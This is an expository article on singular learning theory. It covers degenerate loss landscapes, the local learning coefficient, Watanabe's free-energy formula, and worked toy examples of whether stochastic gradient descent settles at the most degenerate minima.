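# Degenerate regions of the loss landscape under stochastic gradient descent, and which solutions training finds

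## Degenerate landscapes, gradient noise and the Bayesian prediction

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The loss landscape is the surface whose height at each parameter setting is the loss. In large networks, this surface has many directions along which the loss changes little or not at all. Researchers call places with such directions degenerate.

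The standard way to train a network is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The gradient of the loss points in the direction of steepest increase, and SGD takes many small steps the opposite way. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would take too much computation, so SGD estimates it from a small random batch of examples. Each step replaces the parameters w with w − η g(w), where g(w) is the batch's gradient and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The gradient noise is the difference between the batch's gradient and the gradient over all the data.

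A critical point, where the gradient over all the data is zero, may be a minimum or a saddle point, from which the loss falls in at least one direction. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives the curvature in each direction, and directions with zero curvature are called degenerate. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review measurements of the Hessian in trained networks. These measurements usually show a few large eigenvalues (curvatures along the Hessian's principal axes) and many close to zero. In networks with many more parameters than the data require, the best solutions form connected valleys instead of isolated points.

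Many parameter settings therefore fit the training data equally well, and they can disagree on new inputs. A training method's inductive bias is its tendency to end at some of these settings and not others. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe proved, as part of what he calls singular learning theory, that in Bayesian learning probability concentrates on the most degenerate of the equally good solutions as data accumulate. But nobody trains large networks by Bayesian learning, and it is an open question how much of the result holds for SGD.

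### Where degenerate directions come from

A network with two weights is enough to show most of this. It has a single neuron with an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b, so an input x produces the output abx. The output depends only on the product ab, so doubling a and halving b leaves it unchanged. The same is true for a neuron with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, as long as a is multiplied by a positive factor and b is divided by the same factor.

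Suppose the correct output is x, and the inputs have mean square 1. The average squared error is then (ab − 1)², which is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1. At a = b = 1 the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and 4. At a = 10, b = 0.1 the network computes the same function, but the eigenvalues are 0 and about 200. Curvature alone is therefore a poor guide to what a network has learned. Huang and Deng also raise this problem for measures of "flatness" in general.

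Now suppose the correct output is always zero. The loss becomes a²b², and the solutions are the two axes, a = 0 and b = 0. On the axis b = 0 the neuron is dead, meaning it contributes nothing to the output, so its incoming weight a can take any value. At any solution other than the origin, the only degenerate direction is along the axis. At the origin, where the axes cross, every second derivative vanishes. Moving from there along either axis keeps the loss at zero, but moving diagonally raises it.

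Larger networks have the same kinds of slack in greater quantity:

- A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero leaves its incoming weights free. A ReLU neuron that stays at zero on every example leaves its outgoing weights free.
- Two neurons with identical incoming weights produce the same value h. Together they contribute (b₁ + b₂)h to the next layer, so b₁ can rise while b₂ falls by the same amount.

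In an interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, distinguishes two kinds of degeneracy. Rescaling is possible almost everywhere in parameter space, so it does little to separate one solution from another, and he calls such symmetries boring. Other degeneracies exist only at particular solutions. For example, a network that solves its task with half its neurons dead has degeneracies that a network using all of them lacks. These differences could affect which solutions training selects.

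### Measuring degeneracy by volume

To compare solutions one needs a number. Take a minimum of the loss and a small ball around it, and let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in the ball whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε shrinks to zero, so does this volume, and for losses given by real-analytic functions (those that equal their own power series near each point) it follows the law

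V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a positive constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, always a positive rational number, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. Watanabe defined λ for the whole parameter space. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply the definition to the neighbourhood of one particular solution, which gives the local learning coefficient (LLC).

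With one parameter the calculation takes a line. For the loss w², the parameters with loss below ε fill the interval from −√ε to √ε, which has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. For w⁴ the length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At ε = 10⁻⁸ the first interval is 0.0002 long and the second 0.02, a hundred times longer. A lower λ means more degeneracy. (Some papers describe the same ordering from the other end and speak of "more singular" points, or of solution sets of higher dimension, where λ is lower.)

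When the loss near a minimum is a sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares. Murfet's example has ten parameters and a loss that is a sum of eight squares, so two directions are free and λ is 4. When the loss has higher-order terms, λ can no longer be found by halving the number of directions that the Hessian shows as curved.

| Loss near the origin | Degenerate directions in the Hessian | Half the curved directions | Actual λ | m |
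|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| w₁², with w₂ free | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

The Hessian does not determine λ, since it is zero for each of the last three losses, yet one has half the λ of the others. The number of directions in which the loss is exactly constant does not determine λ either. Both w₁² + w₂² and w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ have a single isolated minimum and no such direction, but their values of λ differ.

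For a product of even powers, w₁^(2k₁) w₂^(2k₂), the exponent λ is the smaller of 1/(2k₁) and 1/(2k₂), and m is 2 if they are equal. The general case reduces to this one because a theorem of Heisuke Hironaka guarantees new coordinates in which the loss is locally a product of even powers. The change of coordinates stretches volume by a factor that is also a product of powers, with exponents h₁, h₂, and so on, and λ is the smallest value of (h + 1)/(2k) over all coordinates. For w₁² + w₂², substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and gives a volume factor of |u|, so k = 1, h = 1 and λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as in the table.

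Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible reparameterization does not change λ. It can scale small volumes only by a bounded factor, which affects the constant c but not the exponent. So the two settings of the two-weight network above, with curvatures of 4 and 200, both have λ = 1/2.

λ measures simplicity for a given model, which need not be simplicity in the everyday sense. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight w that outputs w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The identity, at w = 1, has λ = 1/2, while the lookup table, at w = 0, has λ = 1/16 and is therefore much more degenerate. The example is contrived, as they acknowledge, because the weights of real networks do more than blend two ready-made functions. But it shows that a low λ does not by itself imply a simple function. Nobody can compute λ by hand for real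 networks, so researchers estimate it by sampling parameters around the solution.

### What Bayesian learning would choose

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all settings of the weights instead of choosing one. It starts from a prior distribution and reweights each setting by how probable it makes the data, which gives the posterior. If the loss L is the average negative log-probability per example, then after n examples the posterior density at a setting w is proportional to its prior density times exp(−nL(w)). The posterior probability of a region is proportional to the integral of this product over the region. The region's free energy F is minus the logarithm of that integral, so a lower F means a higher probability.

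The volume law gives the approximate size of the integral. Once a setting's loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n, the exponential makes its weight negligible. What remains is roughly exp(−nL), with L now the loss at the minimum, times the volume V(1/n), and that volume is proportional to n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's formula:

F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

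with an error that stays bounded as n grows. In a classical model, whose minimum is a single point with curvature in every direction, λ is half the number of parameters. In networks it can be much smaller.

At equal loss, then, the posterior puts more weight on the solution with the lower λ, and the odds in its favor grow as n raised to the difference between the two coefficients. With coefficients of 10 and 11 and a million examples, the odds are about a million to one, up to a constant. Levine (2026) states in *Math for AI Safety* that a Bayesian learner's expected error on new examples is λ/n to leading order when the model can represent the truth exactly, so in that case a lower λ also means a lower expected error.

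When the losses differ, the posterior trades degeneracy against accuracy. Suppose solution A has λ = 10 and solution B has λ = 50, and B's loss is lower by 0.001 per example. Ignoring smaller terms, the free energy of A minus that of B is 0.001n − 40 log n. At 100,000 examples this is 100 − 460, so the posterior overwhelmingly favours A, the less accurate solution. The difference reaches zero near n = 527,000, and at a million examples it is 1,000 − 553, which favours B. The switch is abrupt, with odds of tens of billions to one for A at 500,000 examples and more than a billion to one for B by 550,000.

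The omitted terms move the crossing only a little in this case. Each unit of difference in the bounded remainders shifts it by about 1,100 examples, and a difference of one in m shifts it by about 2,800. The omitted terms could matter far more if the gap in λ were smaller. Murfet told Filan that nobody knows the lower-order terms in general, and that the formula alone therefore cannot guarantee that a real system, even a toy one, will show the predicted jump.

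The theorem also requires the loss to be real-analytic, which strictly speaking excludes ReLU networks, and n to be large, with no general statement of how large. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) seeks a non-asymptotic version because the theorem gives no guarantees at finite n. The model need not contain the true distribution, since Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) covers cases where it does not. But a condition on the variance of the log-likelihood remains, and Lau and colleagues concede that it is unclear how reasonable that condition is for real data.

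### Why the result does not carry over to SGD

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is a version of gradient descent that approximately samples from the posterior. It adds random noise to each step that is equally strong in every direction (isotropic) and at every point. If SGLD runs long enough with small steps, the time it spends in a region is proportional to the region's posterior probability. The gradient noise of SGD, by contrast, varies in strength with direction and position.

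In the two-weight network, suppose the correct output is zero but the labels are noisy, so that each training target is a random number ξ with mean zero. The squared error on one example is (abx − ξ)². At a point on the axis b = 0, the derivative with respect to a is zero for every example, and the derivative with respect to b is −2ξax. The gradient noise therefore pushes the weights only across the axis, not along it. It is thirty times as strong at a = 3 as at a = 0.1, and it disappears at the origin, the most degenerate point. Isotropic noise would push equally in both directions at all of these points. Without label noise, every SGD gradient on the axis is zero, so a run that lands there stops.

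*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) lists assumptions under which SGD would still sample from a posterior: small steps, random batches much smaller than the dataset, a noise covariance that varies slowly with the parameters, and noise that acts in every direction. The posterior would be tempered, meaning that the data count for more or less than usual, with a temperature proportional to the learning rate divided by the product of dataset size and batch size. The assumptions about noise are the doubtful ones, because in the two-weight example they fail at exactly the degenerate points that the theory is about.

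*What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (2024) proves that SGD can spend most of its time near one minimum even though another is deeper, if the noise near the first is weak enough compared with the noise elsewhere. In the model that *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) solves exactly, SGD ends up on a one-dimensional line in a high-dimensional parameter space. The Bayesian posterior spreads over the whole space, so the standard measure of distance between the two distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is infinite. The Bayesian prediction fails in these cases, but SGD might still concentrate on degenerate solutions more strongly than the posterior does, for reasons unrelated to volume.

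The other difficulty is that a sampler matches the posterior only after it has had time to cross between regions, and training stops after a finite number of steps. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that the order of two limits, infinite time and zero noise, matters. If training runs forever before the noise is lowered to zero, it ends in the posterior's preferred region, but if the noise is removed first, the run stays in whatever minimum it reached, however long it continues. In that work, networks trained with Adam, a common variant of SGD, agree with the Bayesian theory only because the training procedure discards runs that got stuck at poor minima.

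In the worked example, the switch from A to B happens as the dataset grows past 527,000 examples. This is different from a jump halfway through a training run on a fixed dataset, because the formula doesn't include training steps. Murfet told Filan that there is currently no rigorous justification for inferring one from the other. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) likewise calls the relation to SGD conjectural.

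The best theoretical support for a link so far comes from work on isotropic noise. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies the limit of small learning rates, in which the process moves only along the set of zero-loss solutions. The limiting motion he proposes moves towards lower and lower λ and can become stuck there. There is still no full proof that the process converges to this motion, and his methods do not immediately extend to the uneven noise of SGD. Larsson writes that a priori "there is little reason to expect such methods to prefer singular solutions", though he thinks the empirical evidence for such a preference is growing.

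### Four meanings of "degeneracy persists"

Part of the disagreement about SGD is about wording. The claim that SGD "stays in" or "finds" degenerate regions can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

- SGD cannot leave. Once the parameters are inside the region, no sequence of batches moves them out. To test this, start a run inside.
- SGD moves in from nearby. A run that starts close to the region, but outside it, approaches it and stays close with high probability. The test has to compare runs with and without gradient noise, since the loss may simply slope that way.
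- SGD ends at the more degenerate of equally good solutions. This is the only one of the four that matches the Bayesian theorem, and testing it requires solutions with the same loss and different λ.
- SGD slows down. The run spends many steps near the region and then leaves. A plateau in the loss looks like trapping to anyone who stops training too early.

A chain of three weights, with output abcx and correct output x, shows that SGD can get stuck at a degenerate point that is a bad solution. At a = b = c = 0 each derivative contains the product of two other weights, so every batch gradient is zero and SGD can never leave. The Hessian is also zero. But the loss there is 1, as bad as having no network at all, so the point is not one of several equally good solutions and the Bayesian theorem gives no reason to expect a learner there. The point does not attract nearby weights either. If all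 three weights start at 0.01, gradient descent moves them away slowly, and with η = 0.01 they need about 4,900 steps to reach one half. The two-weight chain also has a saddle at the origin, but its Hessian there is not zero, and from the same start its weights need about 200 steps.

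## Landscapes with one or two parameters

With only one or two parameters, researchers can work out λ by hand and run SGD thousands of times to see where it goes. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* (Corlouer and Macé, 2024) does this for four losses. In two of them SGD moved towards the most degenerate minimum, and in the other two it got stuck.

Each model multiplies its input x by p(w), a polynomial in the parameters w. The inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The correct output is always zero, but each training label is a random number ξ from the same distribution, so the labels are pure noise. The average squared error is p(w)² plus a constant, and its minima are the points where p is zero.

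| Loss p(w)² | Less degenerate minimum | More degenerate minimum | What SGD did |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴ | w = −w₀, λ = 1/2 | w = w₀, λ = 1/4 | crossed a barrier to w₀ |
| (w₁² + w₂²)² w₁² | line w₁ = 0, λ = 1/2 | origin, λ = 1/3 | drifted slowly towards the origin |
| (w − w₀)⁶(w + w₀)⁴ | w = −w₀, λ = 1/4 | w = w₀, λ = 1/6 | stayed in the basin where it began |
| (w₁² + w₂²)² w₁⁴ | line w₁ = 0, λ = 1/4, m = 1 | origin, λ = 1/4, m = 2 | stopped on the line |

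The values at the origin follow from the rule for products of powers. Substituting w₁ = uv and w₂ = u turns the second loss into u⁶v²(1 + v²)², with a volume factor of |u|, so λ is the smaller of (1 + 1)/6 and 1/2. In the fourth loss the same substitution gives u⁸v⁴(1 + v²)². Both coordinates now give 1/4, so the origin differs from the rest of the line only in its multiplicity m. (The post drops a factor of ½ from λ, which leaves the ordering unchanged.)

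All of these minima compute the same function, which is zero for every input. The experiments can therefore show which of these equally good parameter settings SGD ends up at, but not whether the more degenerate ones generalise better.

Most of the results follow from the form of the batch gradient. For a batch of B examples it is

2(s p(w) − r) ∇p(w)

where ∇p is the gradient of p, s is the batch average of x², and r is the batch average of xξ. The number s is close to 1. The number r has mean zero and variance σ²/B, where σ² is the variance of the label noise, equal to 1 in these experiments. Every batch therefore moves the parameters along the direction of ∇p, and only the sign and length of the step vary from batch to batch. Where ∇p is zero, no batch moves the parameters at all.

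### Escape from a sharp minimum

The first loss has a sharp minimum at −w₀ and a degenerate one at w₀, with a barrier between them that peaks at −w₀/3. Corlouer and Macé set w₀ = 1.8, η = 0.01 and B = 20, drew 10,000 examples, and started 10,000 runs at random points between the two minima, so about a third of the runs began on the sharp side of the barrier. The share that stayed there fell exponentially, and after 500 steps almost every run was at the degenerate minimum.

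The Bayesian posterior also favours the degenerate minimum. With a flat prior and 10,000 examples, the odds are about 60 to 1. They grow as n^(1/4), where n is the number of examples, so raising them tenfold takes ten thousand times as much data.

Corlouer and Macé attribute the exponential decay to rare batches. A run stays near −w₀ until an unusual batch pushes it up the side of the basin, where the loss is steep enough that the next step may carry it over the barrier. If such events are independent, the same fraction of the remaining runs escapes at every step. Escape required a learning rate above roughly 0.007 and w₀ above roughly 1.6. Batch size mattered much less, which they think is because the noise falls only as 1/√B.

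Increasing w₀ makes the minimum sharper but also raises the barrier. Between w₀ = 1.6 and w₀ = 1.8, the barrier's height doubles and the curvature at −w₀ rises by 60%, yet the runs escape more easily. Under weak isotropic noise, escape would become harder, because the escape time grows exponentially with the barrier's height.

A short calculation suggests that the step size alone may account for much of this. The curvature of p² at the sharp minimum, −w₀, is 32w₀⁴, so a gradient step multiplies a small displacement from that minimum by 1 − 32w₀⁴η. When 32w₀⁴η exceeds 2, each step overshoots and lands farther from the minimum than it started, even without noise. With η = 0.01 this happens above w₀ = 1.58, and with w₀ = 1.8 it happens above η = 0.006. Both limits are close to the thresholds that Corlouer and Macé found. With w₀ = 1.8 and η = 0.01, noiseless gradient descent that starts 0.01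 from the sharp minimum is 1.03 from it after six steps. The top of the barrier is 1.2 from the minimum.

This reading is somewhat uncertain because the post prints the batch loss with a factor of ½ but its gradient without that factor. If the code kept the ½, the limits would be w₀ = 1.88 and η = 0.012. The sharp minimum would then be only just stable without noise at the published settings, and SGD would need the unusual batches to escape it.

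On either reading, the experiment shows that SGD with large steps escapes sharp minima. It does not show whether SGD separately favors lower λ, because the minimum with lower λ also has no curvature.

### A valley that leads to the most degenerate point

The second loss, (w₁² + w₂²)² w₁², has no barrier. Its minima form the line w₁ = 0, which is most degenerate at the origin. Near the line but away from the origin, the loss is approximately w₂⁴w₁², which is curved across the line and flat along it. As data accumulate, the posterior first spreads along the line and then concentrates at the origin.

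In the experiment, 1,000 SGD runs of 5,000 steps moved along the line towards the origin, even though the average gradient on the line is zero. They slowed down as they approached the origin and did not reach it.

On the line, ∇p equals (w₂², 0), so random batches keep pushing the parameters off the line to either side. Off the line, the loss increases with |w₂|, so its gradient has a component that moves w₂ towards zero. The parameters therefore zigzag across the line while drifting slowly along it.

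The size of the drift is easy to estimate when η is small. Near the line, the noise in w₁ has variance 4σ²w₂⁴/B per batch gradient, while the curvature that pulls w₁ back is 2w₂⁴. The two factors of w₂⁴ cancel, and w₁ settles into fluctuations with variance ησ²/B, whatever the value of w₂. The derivative of the loss along the line is 4w₂³w₁². Putting in the average value of w₁² gives an average change in w₂ of

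−4η²σ²w₂³/B per step.

With η = 0.01, B = 20 and σ² = 1, w₂ takes about 75,000 steps to fall from 1 to one half and another 300,000 to fall to one quarter. This fits the slowing that Corlouer and Macé saw, though they tracked the distance to the origin in runs of SGD with momentum, which carries over part of each previous step and speeds up the motion. They conjecture that SGD and the posterior would both end exactly at the origin after infinite time. The formula gives the same limit for SGD, since the drift never reverses.

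The drift is proportional to σ², so it disappears without label noise. It is also proportional to η², so halving the learning rate cuts the drift per step to a quarter. Similar motion is possible where the set of minima has no special point like the origin. Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove that gradient noise causes a systematic drift along degenerate directions in networks with certain continuous symmetries.

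### Where SGD gets stuck

In the third loss, (w − w₀)⁶(w + w₀)⁴, both minima are degenerate. The posterior eventually favours w₀, which has the lower λ. But runs that began in the basin of −w₀ settled there, and none crossed to w₀ during the experiment. Adding momentum did not change this.

Near −w₀, p is approximately proportional to the square of the distance from the minimum, so ∇p is approximately proportional to the distance. The random steps therefore get smaller as a run approaches −w₀. To escape, a run would need many batches in a row that pushed it the same way. Corlouer and Macé note that this is possible in principle but so unlikely that they never observed it.

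More runs ended at w₀ than at −w₀, but only because more of them started in the basin of w₀. The barrier peaks at −w₀/5, so when starting points are drawn uniformly between the two minima, 60% of runs start on the w₀ side. Someone who counted only where runs end could easily mistake this for an attraction towards lower λ.

The Bayesian preference in this landscape is also weak. The two coefficients differ by 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12, so the posterior odds grow as n^(1/12), and multiplying them by ten requires a trillion times as much data.

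The fourth loss, (w₁² + w₂²)² w₁⁴, allows a cleaner comparison because no loss barrier separates the most degenerate minimum from the others. The minima again form the line w₁ = 0, and the origin is the most degenerate. Corlouer and Macé ran SGD 1,000 times for 5,000 steps, with B = 20 and η = 0.01. The runs approached the line and stopped at points spread along its whole length. Their distance from the origin then stayed constant, with or without momentum.

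This loss differs from the second only by one more factor of w₁ in p. The gradient ∇p = (4w₁³ + 2w₁w₂², 2w₁²w₂) is now zero everywhere on the line, so no batch can move the parameters off it, and there is no zigzag or drift. Close to the line, the parameters can still move, but their random steps across it shrink in proportion to w₁, and their steps along it shrink in proportion to w₁².

Of the four experiments, this one disagrees most clearly with the Bayesian prediction, although the prediction is weak here. The line and the origin have the same λ, so their free energies differ only in the term with m, and the odds in favour of the origin grow only as log n. Away from the origin, the posterior density along the line is proportional to 1/|w₂|, so distant points have a substantial share of the probability at any realistic n.

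Degeneracy also slows gradient descent, with or without noise. Near a minimum of the form w^(2k), the gradient is proportional to w^(2k−1). With η = 0.01, moving from w = 0.1 to w = 0.01 takes about 114 steps on w², about 124,000 on w⁴ and over 400 million on w⁶. A run of 5,000 steps is therefore too short to tell whether the parameters stay at a minimum forever or approach or leave it very slowly. For points exactly on the line of the fourth loss, the formula for the batch gradient is enough to determine whether they stay there.

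### Why gradient noise vanishes in degenerate directions

Corlouer and Macé trace all of this to a relation between the gradient noise and the Hessian. At a minimum p is zero, so the gradient on a single example is −2xξ∇p. Since x has mean square 1 and ξ has variance σ², the covariance matrix of this gradient is

4σ² ∇p ∇pᵀ

where ∇p ∇pᵀ is the matrix whose entries are products of two derivatives of p. The Hessian of the loss p² is 2∇p ∇pᵀ + 2p∇²p, where ∇²p is the matrix of second derivatives of p. At a minimum the second term is zero. The noise covariance is therefore exactly 2σ² times the Hessian, and for a batch of B examples it is 2σ²/B times the Hessian.

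If the loss has zero curvature in some direction, the noise has zero variance in that direction. In the second loss, the noise therefore acts across the line but not along it. In the fourth loss, ∇p is zero on the line, so the whole Hessian is zero and there is no noise.

Corlouer and Macé call degenerate directions "sticky" in this sense. In the second loss, however, SGD does move indirectly along the degenerate direction, because the noise moves the parameters sideways to places where the average gradient has a component along the valley. A degenerate direction is fully sticky only if noise cannot move the parameters in any other direction.

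The derivation extends from polynomials times x to any smooth model f(w, x) with squared error, at parameters where the model computes the correct function exactly and the label noise has constant variance σ². The gradient on one example is −2ξ∇f, and its covariance is 4σ² times the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ over the inputs. The Hessian is 2 times the same average, because the errors that multiply the second derivatives of f average to zero for each input. The covariance is therefore again 2σ² times the Hessian. If the curvature in some direction is zero, a small parameter change in that direction leaves the output unchanged, to first order, on essentially every input, so the gradients on individual examples have no component in that direction.

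Away from an exact fit, the noise covariance is only approximately proportional to the Hessian. The post's appendix goes too far in claiming proportionality throughout a neighbourhood of the minimum. For p = w₁w₂, at a point near an axis but not on it, the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian are twice as large as proportionality would require. In one dimension, with p = w^k, the covariance and the Hessian do shrink at the same rate near a degenerate minimum, since both scale as w^(2k−2). Proportionality fails altogether at the top of the barrier in the first loss, where ∇p is zero but p is not, so the noise vanishes while the curvature does not.

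It is unclear how much of this applies to large networks. Corlouer and Macé note that their models are linear in the data, and that developers do not usually train large language models to convergence, so a run may never get near a minimum. Exact zeros of the gradient may also matter less than near-zeros. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (beren, 2025) describes "pseudo-singularities", regions where the differences in loss are too small to stand out from the gradient noise. SGD cannot lower the loss further on average there, so the region is degenerate for practical purposes. In the fourth loss, SGD stops on the line because there is no noise there, whereas in a pseudo-singularity it makes no progress because the noise is too large relative to the slope. SGD would keep moving within such a region, and it would still be unclear where it settles.

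### How isotropic noise moves along the minima

Larsson studies what happens when the noise does not vanish. His starting point is the equation

dX = −β∇V(X) dt + √2 dW

where V is the loss, dW is isotropic random noise and β is large. It describes SGLD, or an idealised SGD with isotropic noise, at a learning rate of η = 1/β. One unit of time corresponds to 1/η² steps, which is 10,000 steps at η = 0.01. As β grows, the gradient confines the parameters ever more tightly to the zero set of V, the points with zero loss. The noise still moves them along it.

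Larsson divides the zero set into strata, each of which contains the points with one particular pair of values (λ, m). One stratum is deeper than another if its λ is lower, or if its λ is the same and its m is higher. His example is the loss

V = x₁^(2k₁) x₂^(2k₂)

whose zero set consists of the two axes. Suppose the process starts on the x₁-axis, away from the origin. The coordinate x₂ is then fast: the loss holds it near zero, and it fluctuates rapidly. The coordinate x₁ is slow, because near the axis the loss hardly depends on it.

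On the time scale of the fast variable, x₁ is practically constant. The density of x₂ is then proportional to exp(−βV), and integration by parts shows that the average of βV under this density is 1/(2k₂), whatever the value of x₁. The gradient moves x₁ at the rate −β ∂V/∂x₁, which equals −2k₁βV/x₁. Replacing βV by its average gives the motion of the slow variable:

dx₁ ≈ −(k₁/k₂)(1/x₁) dt + √2 dW₁

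The first term pulls x₁ towards the origin, and the pull grows without limit as x₁ gets small.

The pull toward the origin comes from the shape of the valley around the axis. Near the origin, the loss rises more slowly with distance from the axis, so the valley is wider there, with a width proportional to |x₁|^(−k₁/k₂). A particle moving at random in the valley spends time in each part in proportion to its width. The same volume effect makes the Bayesian posterior favour a low λ.

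x₁ follows a Bessel process. When d is a whole number, this process is the distance of a randomly moving particle from its starting point in d dimensions, and its outward drift is (d − 1) divided by that distance. The particle never returns exactly to its starting point unless d is below 2, in which case it always does. The formula also makes sense when d is a fraction or negative. Matching the drifts gives d = 1 − k₁/k₂, which is always below 1, so x₁ always reaches the origin. Its behavior after that depends on the exponents.

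- If k₁ > k₂, the dimension is negative on the x₁-axis. After reaching the origin, the process never returns to that axis. It continues along the x₂-axis, where λ is 1/(2k₁) instead of 1/(2k₂). On the new axis the dimension is 1 − k₂/k₁, between 0 and 1, so the process keeps returning to the origin and leaving it again.
- If k₁ = k₂, the dimension is zero on both axes, and the process stops at the origin for good. The origin has the same λ as the axes but a multiplicity of 2.

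In both cases the process moves only to deeper strata. Larsson argues that this holds in general and that the process would end in the deepest stratum it can reach by moving continuously through the zero set.

On the second loss of Corlouer and Macé, isotropic noise and SGD's own noise both pull the parameters along a line of minima toward the origin, but the strength of the pull changes in opposite ways. Near the line, the loss is w₂⁴w₁². The pull along it is 2/|w₂| per unit of time under isotropic noise and proportional to |w₂|³ under SGD's noise. As w₂ falls from 1 to 0.1, the pull from isotropic noise becomes ten times stronger, while the pull from SGD's noise becomes a thousand times weaker. Isotropic noise therefore brings the parameters to the origin in finite time, whereas SGD only gets closer and closer.

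For the two one-parameter losses, the limit that Larsson studies predicts no motion, because the zero set consists of two separate points and the time isotropic noise needs to cross the barrier between them grows exponentially with β. Isotropic noise with very small steps would therefore also leave the runs in the third loss near −w₀, so the runs that stayed there are not evidence of a weakness specific to SGD.

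### The loss x₁⁴x₂⁴ under both kinds of noise

For V = x₁⁴x₂⁴, the two kinds of noise lead SGD to different places. Here k₁ = k₂ = 2, and the model is p = x₁²x₂². Suppose a run starts close to the x₁-axis, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.1, where the correct output is zero and the labels are noisy as before.

The gradient ∇p = (2x₁x₂², 2x₁²x₂) vanishes on both axes, so an SGD run that lands on either axis stays there. Every batch step is a multiple of ∇p, and a small step along ∇p changes x₁² − x₂² only by terms of order η². The noise can therefore move the run back and forth along a curve of constant x₁² − x₂², but hardly from one such curve to another. The curve through the starting point meets the x₁-axis at x₁ = √(1 − 0.01), about 0.995. With small steps, SGD comes to rest near that point, almost a full unit from the origin, whichever batches it draws.

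Isotropic noise keeps x₂ fluctuating around zero, and the valley widens towards the origin, which pulls x₁ inwards. The slow variable, x₁, follows a Bessel process of dimension zero. Starting from x₁ = a, it reaches the origin by time t with probability exp(−a²/(4t)). From a = 1, half of the runs arrive within 0.36 units of time and 78% within one unit. At η = 0.01, these times correspond to roughly 3,600 and 10,000 steps. The step counts are approximate because x₂ still fluctuates by about 0.3 at that learning rate and the fast and slow variables are not cleanly separated.

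The result for SGD depends on training without weight decay, a common addition that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Weight decay would carry a point on the axis to the origin even without noise, and even if the origin were no more degenerate than its neighbours, so reaching the origin would be little evidence about λ. Larsson shows that his analysis extends to weight decay, which adds an inward drift along each stratum.

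### The objection that SGD has no mechanism

Ege Erdil's *My impression of singular learning theory* (LessWrong, June 2023) argues that the basic ideas of the theory need no advanced geometry. It treats SGD as sampling parameters with probability proportional to exp(−βL), where L is the loss, so SGD favours functions that many parameter settings compute. A commenter replied that this idea is decades older than the current interest in the theory. The commenter identified the new claim as being that probability gathers at singular points, such as places where several valleys cross, but saw no mechanism that would attract SGD to such points. The commenter found attraction to broad basins in general plausible, but said the theory isn't needed to predict it.

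Erdil answered that the factor exp(−βL) already accounts for the geometry of the landscape. This is correct for a sampler with isotropic noise and unlimited time, but for SGD it assumes what the commenter doubted. Erdil conceded that a rigorous derivation is difficult because the noise of SGD is not constant, though he expected the difference to be negligible. His calculation elsewhere in the thread gives some reason to doubt this. He found that SGD would be equivalent to a Bayesian update on the whole dataset at a learning rate on the order of 2Nb/D, where N is the number of parameters, b the batch size and D the amount of data. For a language model with 20 training tokens per parameter and batches of a million tokens, this gives a learning rate of about 100,000, whereas learning rates in practice are usually below 0.01. He called the result "a pretty bad prediction" and concluded that the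 picture probably leaves out something important.

The commenters also disagreed about whether the choice of point matters. One used the loss θ₁²θ₂², whose minima are the two axes, and said that the theory predicts the origin, but acknowledged that every point on the axes computes the same function. Erdil asked why understanding how networks generalise would require knowing which point is more likely. The reply was that training stops before it reaches a minimum exactly. The model multiplies its input by 0.01 when θ₁ = 0.01 and θ₂ = 1, but by only 0.0001 when both weights are 0.01. A run that stops near the origin is therefore closer to the correct function than one that stops equally far from an ordinary point on an axis. The advantage is small, and neither side gave an example where the choice of point changes how a trained network generalises.

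Larsson's analysis supplies the missing mechanism for isotropic noise. It applies at the crossings of valleys, the points the objection is about, and gives an explicit force that grows as the parameters approach them.

Larsson's result is narrower than this picture. For finite β, a Dirichlet form determines the random process. This form measures how quickly functions vary over parameter space, with each point weighted by exp(−βV). Larsson proves that near each stratum, after multiplication by β^λ(log β)^(1−m), these forms converge to a form on the stratum alone, and that the limit corresponds to a continuous random process there. He leaves open whether the original process converges to the limiting one, and whether the processes on separate strata combine into a single process that moves from one stratum to the next. Like Watanabe's theorem, his proofs require an analytic loss, but they concern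 the loss on a fixed dataset, whereas the theorem concerns the average loss over all possible data as n grows.

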